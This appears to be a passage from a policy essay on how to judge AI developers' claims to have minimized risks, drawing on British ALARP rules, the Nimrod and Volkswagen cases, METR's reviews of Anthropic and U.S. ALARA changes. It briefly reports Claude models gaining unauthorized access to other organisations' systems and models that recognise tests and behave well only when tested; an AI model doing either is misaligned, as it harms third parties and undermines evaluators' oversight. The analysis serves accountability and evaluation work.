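Data from real use avoid many of these problems because the people asking the questions want the answers. They can also reveal failures that no tester thought of. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. These incidents show that the failure can happen outside a test, but not how often it does, because other cases may have gone unnoticed.

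Data from real use are only as reliable as the monitoring that produces them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, and raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A classifier can do very well in a test, but it can't catch dangerous requests that never reach it. If a company reports few failures in real use, anyone judging its safety should ask what share of the traffic it checked and whether it tested its monitors by planting known failures.

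Many harms also happen after the conversation ends. If a voter misses an election because a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline, the conversation log will have no record of it.

An outsider with access to internal records can see which tests the company ran but did not publish, how many versions it tried, and whether the training team had seen the test questions. They can also compare what the company knew with what it told the public.

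### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, made such a comparison in 2026. It was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but a company could describe a model's failure rate in the same way.

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

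METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

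The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A developer might likewise announce that a failure rate is "below 1 percent" when its best estimate is 0.99 percent and the true rate could easily be 2 percent. A judge should ask for the estimate and its range, not only whether the estimate is below a limit.

Readers cannot fully check METR's own conclusion because they cannot see all the records behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most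 of the continuing speed-up were also redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full version.

The strongest remaining public evidence was an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably doubt that the pace of progress had doubled. Anyone who accepts METR's conclusion is relying partly on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot check.

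An evaluator can also reject a company's argument without concluding that its models are dangerous. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That finding alone would defeat the claim under a standard like the British test, which requires the developer to prove that it did enough.

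### Evaluators' access and right to publish

The value of an outside evaluator's approval depends on what the evaluator could see and publish. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review. Anthropic didn't block it or redact anything, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions.

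Anthropic announced better terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | The internal report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
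| METR staff inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More than it has over METR |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within a scope agreed for each | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation unusually deep access. For the November assessment, METR spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on training and computing power. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, which may notice different problems, but an agreed scope could leave out the records that matter most. A delay could also keep the public from learning of a problem until after OpenAI has released the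 model.

METR's terms with Anthropic allow it to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without this right, readers might not be able to tell a report based mainly on secret evidence from one that left out only a few trade secrets.

Both companies still choose which evaluators to admit. A government could demand the records instead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report.

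### When to reject the claim

A judge should reject a claim of minimization as unproven on any of these findings, even if the model may turn out to be safe:

- The developer trained on the test, or on cases very like it, and claims a broader improvement without results from a different test.
- The improvement disappears when testers change a name, the wording or the tools available to the model.
- The model recognises many of the tests, and the developer has not estimated how it behaves when it doesn't.
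- The developer picked the best-scoring of many versions and did not test it again on new prompts.
- Some users can reach the model without a safeguard that was active in the test.
- Failures in real use are more common than the tests predicted, or the developer has no reliable way to detect them.
- The company's internal estimates are worse or less certain than its published ones, and the difference could change the decision.

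## How the duty is gamed or left empty

A duty-holder usually writes the case that it has complied, and pays for any safeguard that the case shows to be necessary. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a study by the Health and Safety Laboratory, uses 26 case studies to contrast good assessments with faulty ones. Some of the faults are honest mistakes, such as overlooking a hazard, but others nearly always help the duty-holder, such as assessing risk to justify a decision that managers have already made.

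### Reverse ALARP

In *reverse ALARP*, a company justifies removing a safeguard, or leaving it broken, with the gross-disproportion argument that British law allows for declining a new one. Suppose a gas detector fails on an oil platform that its owner plans to close in two years. A replacement would cost £300,000 and prevent £5,000 of expected harm a year, or £10,000 before the platform closes. The cost is 30 times the benefit, so the owner leaves the detector broken.

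The offshore industry's own trade body, Oil & Gas UK, rejects this argument. Its *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) says the safeguard's original installation shows that repairing or replacing it is good practice, which the owner must follow whatever the result of the calculation. The owner may leave it out only if the original reason for it has changed, for example because the platform no longer handles gas.

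This rule can be wasteful. Some safeguards are mistakes from the start, and companies may hesitate to try new ones they can never remove. But the calculation is easy to distort because it depends on how long the platform will keep running. Over ten years, the detector would prevent £50,000 of harm and cost only six times that. An owner who keeps postponing the closure by two years can refuse the detector each time.

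The chemical plant at Bhopal is an extreme example of what can happen when a company removes protection to save money. In mid-1984, its managers shut down the refrigeration unit meant to keep a tank of methyl isocyanate cold. That December, water got into the tank and set off a reaction that heat speeds up, and the gas escaped over the city.

An AI developer may be using reverse ALARP if a safeguard disappears between two versions of a product and the only stated reason is cost. For example, it might switch off the filter on an old model because few people still use it. To catch this, an outsider needs a list of the safeguards in each version. The developer should then have to show that the hazard has gone or that a replacement works at least as well. Many AI safeguards are experimental, so it would also be reasonable to allow removal when measurements show that the safeguard never reduced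 the risk much.

### Inflated costs and missing options

A developer can easily inflate the cost of a safety measure because outsiders don't know what the developer actually spends. For example, a developer that was going to buy new servers anyway can count the whole purchase as a cost of the safety filter that will run on them.

A cost forecast can also be far too high because it assumes that nobody will find a cheaper method. In 1974 the American plastics industry fought a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, which causes a rare liver cancer. A study for the industry warned that the limit could eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs and cost at least $65 billion. It assumed that manufacturers could not comply and would have to shut down. They met the limit within about two years, partly by capturing gas that their equipment had been leaking, and the industry kept growing.

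A single large cost estimate with no breakdown is a warning sign. The company should list each cost, leave out anything it would have bought anyway, and compare the total with what others have paid for the same safeguard. If it later adopts the safeguard, it should publish the actual cost beside the estimate so that readers can judge how far to trust its next one.

A company can also avoid an expensive safeguard by leaving it off the list of options. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could reach very hot pipes (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). In September 2006, a fire broke out in that compartment on a Nimrod flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

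A list of options for reducing risk is suspicious if every option is either nearly free or extremely expensive, because it probably omits the ones in between. The people who run the system every day are well placed to suggest the missing ones. But no one at the Nimrod aircraft's home base helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The order in which a company considers safeguards can change which ones it must adopt, so it can use a cheap safeguard to make a better one look too expensive for its benefit. For example, if the company first adds a warning label that prevents most of the harm, a redesign has less harm left to prevent, and the company may be able to decline it.

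Oil & Gas UK recognises this problem and advises companies to consider each measure's type and how certain its effect is. Like the eliminate-first rules, it prefers removing a hazard to limiting the damage, so a redesign would usually take priority over a label. The guidance does not require companies to follow this preference, so anyone judging a company should check whether it adopted a cheap safeguard just before it evaluated a better one.

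### Salami slicing

A large risk can look negligible if the company divides it into enough parts. HSE's study calls one version of this "salami slicing", where an employer divides a dangerous job among several people. Suppose a task would give one full-time worker a 1 in 500 chance of dying each year, which is above HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000. If ten workers share the task equally, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance, which is in the middle band, but the expected number of deaths is the same.

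An AI developer can do the same with categories of failure. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and prevents $50,000 of harm in each of 40 categories, such as wrong doses, dangerous recipes and bad electrical advice. If the developer considers one category at a time, the filter appears to cost 20 times its benefit. Across all 40 categories, it prevents $2 million of harm, twice its cost, so the developer must adopt it even with a disproportion factor of 1.

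The European Court of Justice ruled on a similar gap in 1999. Ireland required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only if a project covered at least 50 hectares. No peat project had been assessed, although mechanised digging was steadily destroying valuable bogs. The Court held that a country may not set thresholds that let developers avoid assessment by splitting projects, and that Ireland had to consider the projects' cumulative effect.

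The remedy is for the developer to add up a safeguard's benefits across every failure it prevents and every person it protects. The developer should also subtract any harm it moves to other people, such as the human reviewers who have to read a chatbot's most disturbing conversations.

### Flattering baselines

Almost any system looks safe beside a bad enough alternative. Some AI companies measure their risk against their competitors', which can lower standards across the industry. A company can also compare a product with an idealised version of that product. Oil & Gas UK warns that general failure statistics, though useful for designing a platform, are unlikely to represent the risk from ageing equipment with known problems. Haddon-Cave found that the British military assessed old aircraft "as designed" and ignored their deterioration since.

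Another common baseline is human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject it for military AI because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. Suppose pharmacists and a chatbot each give a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers. The pharmacists' mistakes are scattered and a colleague may catch them, while the chatbot may give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks about one drug. The comparison with people still matters to a patient deciding whom to ask, but it does not show that the developer has minimized the failure, because that depends on what else the developer could have done.

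A company can also promise an improvement it already expects. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) consider this possibility for voluntary pollution programmes that offer no particular incentive to cut emissions. A firm whose emissions are about to fall anyway can join and take the credit. Invented answers may become rarer with each new generation of models, so an AI company that promises to halve them may only be predicting what would happen anyway.

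Anyone judging a company's claim should ask when the company chose its baseline and what the result would be under the obvious alternatives. If the claim depends on one particular baseline, the company should also publish the absolute failure rate.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod's safety case is the best-documented example of a company and its customer going through the required steps without looking for danger. New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, to find and control hazards before they caused an accident. The Nimrod's took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

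Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry into the accident and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. By the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire would be consistent with a chance of about 10 percent a year that the fleet would have one. The most likely source of the fire was fuel overflowing during refuelling in the air, and the manufacturer fitted permanent equipment for such refuelling only in about 1989.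 The relevant record for that hazard was therefore only about half as long.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. It left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. The review found that when BAE handed over the analysis in 2004, it deliberately did not disclose how much of it was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

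This could happen without anyone falsifying a calculation, because each organisation could point to another's approval and the file was long enough to look thorough. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described safety cases written to argue that equipment was safe instead of to find out what might make it unsafe. Auditors tended to check whether the company had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had reported similar faults in railway safety cases in 2001, after the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

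Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable if people used them properly. He recommended keeping them short and easy to understand, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also wanted the military to write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, because outside consultants often had little practical knowledge of the aircraft.

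The people who build an AI model know most about how it can fail, so they should write the safety case, and outsiders should look for flaws in it. The Nimrod aircraft had an independent safety adviser, but this made no difference because the adviser did not read the reports. When an outside body has approved a safety case, readers should find out what that body read and whether its review changed anything.

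The clearest sign that a developer assumed its conclusion in advance is that no finding could have changed it. A judge can ask an AI developer which results would have stopped the release, and whether anybody wrote them down before the tests. The developer should also list the hazards it has not resolved. The judge should be suspicious if the developer announced the release date before the analysis began and its safety case lists no open hazards.

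### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen gamed the measurement itself. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. Volkswagen's software detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, then ran the full pollution controls during the test and weakened them on the road.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so diesel emission controls could work on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next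 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

The researchers found Volkswagen's cheating because they measured the cars in real use and Volkswagen did not control the measurement. Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have exposed it, because every car would have passed. Europe later added a road test to its approval process for new cars.

AI companies can also submit a different version of a model for testing than the one they release. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high rank for its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version adjusted for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. LMArena doesn't measure safety, but a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test. An evaluator should therefore confirm that the tested system is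 the one users get, and repeat some of the tests through an ordinary customer account. Models that recognise tests create a similar problem because they may behave well only when tested, but a model can learn to do this without any engineer intending it.

### Duties with nothing in them

If a company promises to "minimize" a failure but does not define a measure or a limit, and nobody outside the company can judge the result, it can always claim success without having to game the duty.

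*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of gap by scoring the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion.

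| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to estimate some AI risks, but that doesn't excuse failing to appoint an auditor. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

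The parts companies leave empty are often the ones that would settle a dispute. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider cannot show that a company broke its promise.

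These scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Scoring also involves judgement, though the researchers published their reasons for all 780 individual scores. The criteria come from a proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study, so the companies are marked against one group's idea of a good framework. The scores are also out of date for companies that have since revised their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

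*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies passages in OpenAI's April 2025 framework by how strongly they push the reader, from allowing an action to demanding it. It concludes that the framework demands no evaluation of any risk, and requests some evaluation in only 3 of the 24 categories in a widely used catalogue of AI risks.

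Neither result is as damaging as it sounds. The catalogue includes unfair discrimination and environmental damage, which a framework for catastrophic risks is not meant to cover. The researchers argue that the framework can't demand anything, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That reasoning would apply to any company's voluntary policy, so the second result reveals little about OpenAI in particular.

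Coggins and colleagues' findings about authority are more useful. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, sets the work's budget and staffing, and may reject the group's advice. The chief executive can also decide without the group. Coggins and colleagues write that the chief executive also co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions, but OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee would become independent, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Its independence gives OpenAI's promise somewhat more force than they allow, though the framework does not state when the committee must overrule the chief executive.

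According to Coggins and colleagues, OpenAI also has a rule of giving priority to risks that are, among other things, measurable. This is sensible for a team with limited time, but it can leave a duty empty. It gives a company a reason not to develop a measure for an awkward risk, because the company can leave the risk off its main list until a measure exists.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses companies' research, testing and public conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. It found no procedure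 at xAI linking a breach of the company's thresholds to a decision about release.

The grades are harder to check than Stelling and colleagues' scores. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and a company's grade depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The grades use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so they do not reflect OpenAI's pause that August.

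Both studies rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the Index grades frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use. Neither study shows that higher-scoring companies' models fail less often. The scores are better evidence of what a company has left itself free to do.

The companies also write much of the practice that others judge them by. OpenAI reportedly took its rules for choosing risks partly from Meta, and several leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety practices and comments on policy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept.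 Starr recommended a maximum risk from nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the same as HSE's later limit for the public.

Governments share the blame for this, since the EU's code lets each company set its own limits and California's law sets none. Standards written by industry are not necessarily weak. Oil companies helped write the guidance that forbids reverse ALARP, although the rule costs them money. But they wrote it under a regulator that published its own expectations and could prosecute a company that did too little. AI companies' standards would be more credible if an independent body could reject them.

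### When flexible duties work

Loose duties have sometimes reduced harm, which is the best reply to these complaints. During the 1990s, several U.S. states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. These laws generally let factories choose their methods and often did not require them to carry out their plans, so the laws were nearly empty by the standards of the AI scorecards.

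These planning laws still seem to have worked. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied the laws of 14 states, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, and found that plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. One explanation is that managers who had to trace where their chemicals went discovered that they were wasting money on them.

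*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used the different dates on which states adopted such programmes to separate their effect from the general trend. It found that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 significantly affected releases. Related research found larger reductions in states that had set a statewide goal, even though most of those states had no penalty for missing it. A public numerical target may therefore do some good even without a penalty.

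The measures a factory takes under its plan also matter. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) examined about 370,000 projects to reduce toxic chemicals at their source between 1991 and 2012. The average project cut releases of the chemical it targeted by 9 to 16 percent in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. Either would have satisfied a duty to adopt "some measure".

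All this research depends on what factories reported about themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant may start to admit releases it used to hide if it expects an inspector to check its figures, but it can underreport if it expects no check. If the planning laws changed how honestly plants reported, the figures would misstate how much pollution the laws prevented.

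Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that flexible duties deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that planning duties suit industries whose members differ too much for one set of rules and whose results are hard for the government to measure. AI fits that description well, but without a way to measure results, nobody can tell a serious plan from an empty one.

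Federal law already required the factories to report their releases of listed chemicals every year, in pounds, to a public inventory, so a neighbour or a reporter could compare one plant with another. AI companies have no equivalent. They publish different tests and define failures differently, and they change both the tests and the definitions between models. A regulator could let each developer choose its safeguards but require all of them to report, for example, the share of answers that give a dangerous dose, using the same definition and a sample that the regulator could check.

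Companies also have more incentive to prevent some failures than others. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money, and a chatbot that invents fewer answers keeps more customers, so a duty to plan may be enough to make a company notice profitable improvements. A company gains much less by preventing its model from helping a criminal attack a stranger. For failures like that, a planning duty needs a limit that somebody outside the company can enforce.

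## When the judgement has to be made again

A claim to have minimized a failure is true only as of a particular date. A developer may have adopted every reasonable safeguard when it released a model in March. By September, a filter it rejected may cost a tenth as much, or attackers may have found a way around the filters it chose. Either change makes the claim out of date, even though the model is the same.

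### The British rules on review

British law treats the duty as continuing. HSE tells its inspectors that duty-holders must keep their risks and the available safeguards under review as circumstances, technology and knowledge change. Good practice changes too, so a plant that met the standard when it opened can later fall below it.

Owners of old plants get more leeway than builders of new ones, because a late safeguard often costs more and protects people for less time. Suppose a blast wall would cost £50,000 in a new plant and prevent £40,000 of expected harm over the plant's life. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must build it. Halfway through the plant's life, the same wall might cost £600,000 because the company would have to stop production, and it would prevent only £20,000 of expected harm. The company may then decline to build it, because the cost is 30 times the benefit,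 well above the factor of 10.

The owner must still look for a partial upgrade or an alternative. If stronger windows in the control room would cost £60,000 and prevent £10,000 of harm, the owner would have to fit them.

HSE says it is a fallacy that ALARP requires standards to keep rising. It encourages continual improvement but treats it separately from deciding whether a risk is low enough. Even if a better safeguard comes onto the market every year, a duty-holder has to buy it only if the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

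Controls can also be relaxed, though HSE expects this to be exceptional. Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. In both cases controls are relaxed because the risk is lower, whereas a company using reverse ALARP relaxes them only to save money.

HSE also lets a company drop from a higher standard it set for itself to the recognised one. This would be easy to abuse in AI, which has few recognised standards, because a developer could call almost any safeguard a voluntary extra. A fair test is to count a safeguard as an extra only if the developer did not rely on it when claiming to have minimized the risk.

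The leeway for old plants applies only partly to AI. A developer can put a new filter around a model that is already in use, so the model's age is a poor excuse for not adding one. Retraining the model is more like rebuilding the plant. A developer can't add anything to copies that people have downloaded, so before releasing a model for download, the developer has to consider attacks that nobody has invented yet.

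### "As low as reasonably achievable"

A continuing duty to reduce risk need not require endless spending on ever smaller risks. Radiation protection is the best place to test this, because its regulators have required something similar for about fifty years. Under the principle of *as low as reasonably achievable* (ALARA), an operator must keep people's radiation doses below the legal limits, and then reduce them further where it reasonably can. Cost has always counted in deciding what is reasonable. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* quotes a definition that takes social, technical, economic and practical considerations into account.

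ALARA follows from the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. If that is right, no dose is completely safe.

The evidence for the model comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombs, many of whom received high doses. The July 2026 proposal by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of radioactive material, explains why low doses are hard to study. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so researchers couldn't distinguish a few extra deaths from very low doses. They therefore extrapolate from higher doses, and the true risk at the lowest doses could be lower than the model predicts, or even zero.

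Doses are measured in *rem*. A chest X-ray gives about a hundredth of a rem, and the U.S. limit for adult radiation workers is 5 rem a year. Regulators add up the doses of everyone exposed to get a total in *person-rem*, so ten workers who receive half a rem each have a collective dose of 5 person-rem.

Under ALARA, the average collective dose to workers at a U.S. reactor fell from nearly 800 person-rem in 1980 to below 100 by the mid-2010s. ALARA was not the only cause. Doses around 1980 were unusually high because plants were making changes after the Three Mile Island accident. Operators also save money by keeping radiation down, since work in more radioactive areas is slower and needs more checks. Still, McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the average worker's dose has been well below the legal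 limit with ALARA in place.

The complaint is that operators now spend too much to avoid trivial doses. According to the NRC, companies have often applied the standard "without a reasonable stopping point", and have come to expect that they must use any available means of reducing a dose. The amount they will pay to avoid radiation varies widely and is generally well above the NRC's own value. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost.

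Suppose a $26,000 shield spares ten workers half a rem each. It avoids 5 person-rem, worth $26,000 at that price, so its benefit equals its cost. A second $26,000 shield spares them only another twentieth of a rem each, worth $2,600 in total. An operator using an ordinary cost-benefit test would stop after the first shield, because the second costs ten times its benefit.

A duty to minimize can therefore end well before the risk reaches zero, even if every dose does some harm. But someone has to set the price at which the duty ends, and operators have to be able to rely on that price during an inspection.

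### The U.S. retreat from ALARA

In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. According to the order, as quoted by AIP, they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", such as protecting people against less radiation than they receive from nature.

The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, acted first, although the order had not told it to. Camacho (2026) reported in *DOE kills radiation safety standard* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended the department's use of ALARA on 9 January 2026. According to Facilities Dive, Wright argued in his memo that ALARA rests on a flawed calculation of risk and adds unnecessary cost. Camacho (2026) added in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* that the department wanted to make it easier for private companies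 to develop advanced reactors.

A week after the memo, the department denied the change. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who wrote that "as of now, ALARA standards have not been removed or modified". Both accounts could be true if Wright had changed the policy but the department had not yet rewritten its detailed rules. By late July, McDermott reported that the department had stopped using ALARA.

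The NRC proposed its own change on 1 July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to put into regulations. It also rejected a threshold below which cancer risk disappears. According to one analysis it cites, any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well under the 5 rem that a worker may receive in a year.

The NRC would nevertheless delete ALARA from its rules and replace it with a "graded approach", in which an operator must take stricter measures as doses pass set levels. These measures are meant to keep doses within the legal limit. An operator whose doses were safely below the limit would no longer have a general duty to reduce them further.

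The proposal was not yet final on 1 September 2026. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated that day, shows that the public comment period had closed on 31 August and that the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, the companies the NRC licenses must still follow ALARA.

Only five years earlier, in 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to abolish ALARA. Some of the petitions' supporters argued that the principle was too expensive. The NRC explained that an operator complies by taking reasonable measures and does not need to reach the lowest possible dose. It still considers that description of the rule correct, but now thinks the rule works differently in practice.

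Defenders of ALARA mostly accept that it could be clearer. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told McDermott that the NRC should improve the rule instead of eliminating it, and that critics wrongly think it requires the lowest dose at any cost. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to define "reasonable". The NRC says in its proposal that merely clarifying what ALARA was meant to do would not solve the problem permanently. That is a weak reason not to try a binding price per person-rem, which would let operators and inspectors know exactly where to stop.

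The legal limit also becomes more important if the duty to reduce doses further below it disappears. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year for workers. The NRC once declined to match this, partly because workers were already receiving less. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that the U.S. may need to adopt the international limit if ALARA is dropped. David Richardson, an epidemiologist, told Scientific American that, under the linear model, workers who actually received 5 rem every year of their careers would have a 20 percent higher lifetime risk of cancer.

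Doses may not rise nearly that far. The industry says it will keep reducing them, and the NRC expects existing companies to comply without changing their programmes. But the expected savings are small too. The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that the proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year in total, apart from benefits it could not quantify. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year, or a tenth of a rem for each of 20,000 workers, would cancel the saving.

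Higley also gave a good example of ALARA causing harm. A worker entering an area with radioactive dust may wear a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a low dose. The equipment slows the worker down and can cause heat stress, which may be more dangerous than the radiation. Someone doing a proper ALARA assessment would count that danger and might decide against the respirator, so the example is a better argument for careful assessment than for abolishing ALARA.

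### Triggers for a deployed model

An AI developer can decide before release which events would change the result of its assessment, and which parts it would then have to redo. It doesn't need to repeat the whole assessment every day.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper or stronger safeguard appears | The cost or effect of an option | The comparison of cost with benefit for that option |
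| Somebody publishes a new attack | The effort an attacker needs | The attack tests, including the new method |
| The number of users multiplies | The number of failures | Comparisons for safeguards with a fixed cost |
| The model gains a tool | The harm that one failure can do | The severity scale and the value of the harm |
| An incident suggests that the failure rate was wrong | The failure rate | The measurement, and every comparison that used it |

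The cost of safeguards can fall quickly, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, so a developer that rejects a safeguard because of its cost should set an early date to review that decision.

Growth in the number of users matters most when a safeguard costs the same however many people it protects. Suppose a team of specialists would cost $1 million a month and halve a failure that happens once in a million conversations and does $5,000 of harm. With 10 million conversations a month, the team would prevent five failures, worth $25,000. The cost is 40 times the benefit, so the developer may decline to hire the team. With 200 million conversations, the team would prevent 100 failures, worth $500,000. The cost is then twice the benefit, so a developer using a disproportion factor of 3 must hire the team. Growth would not make a filter that costs a fixed amount per conversation better value, because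 its cost would rise with its benefit.

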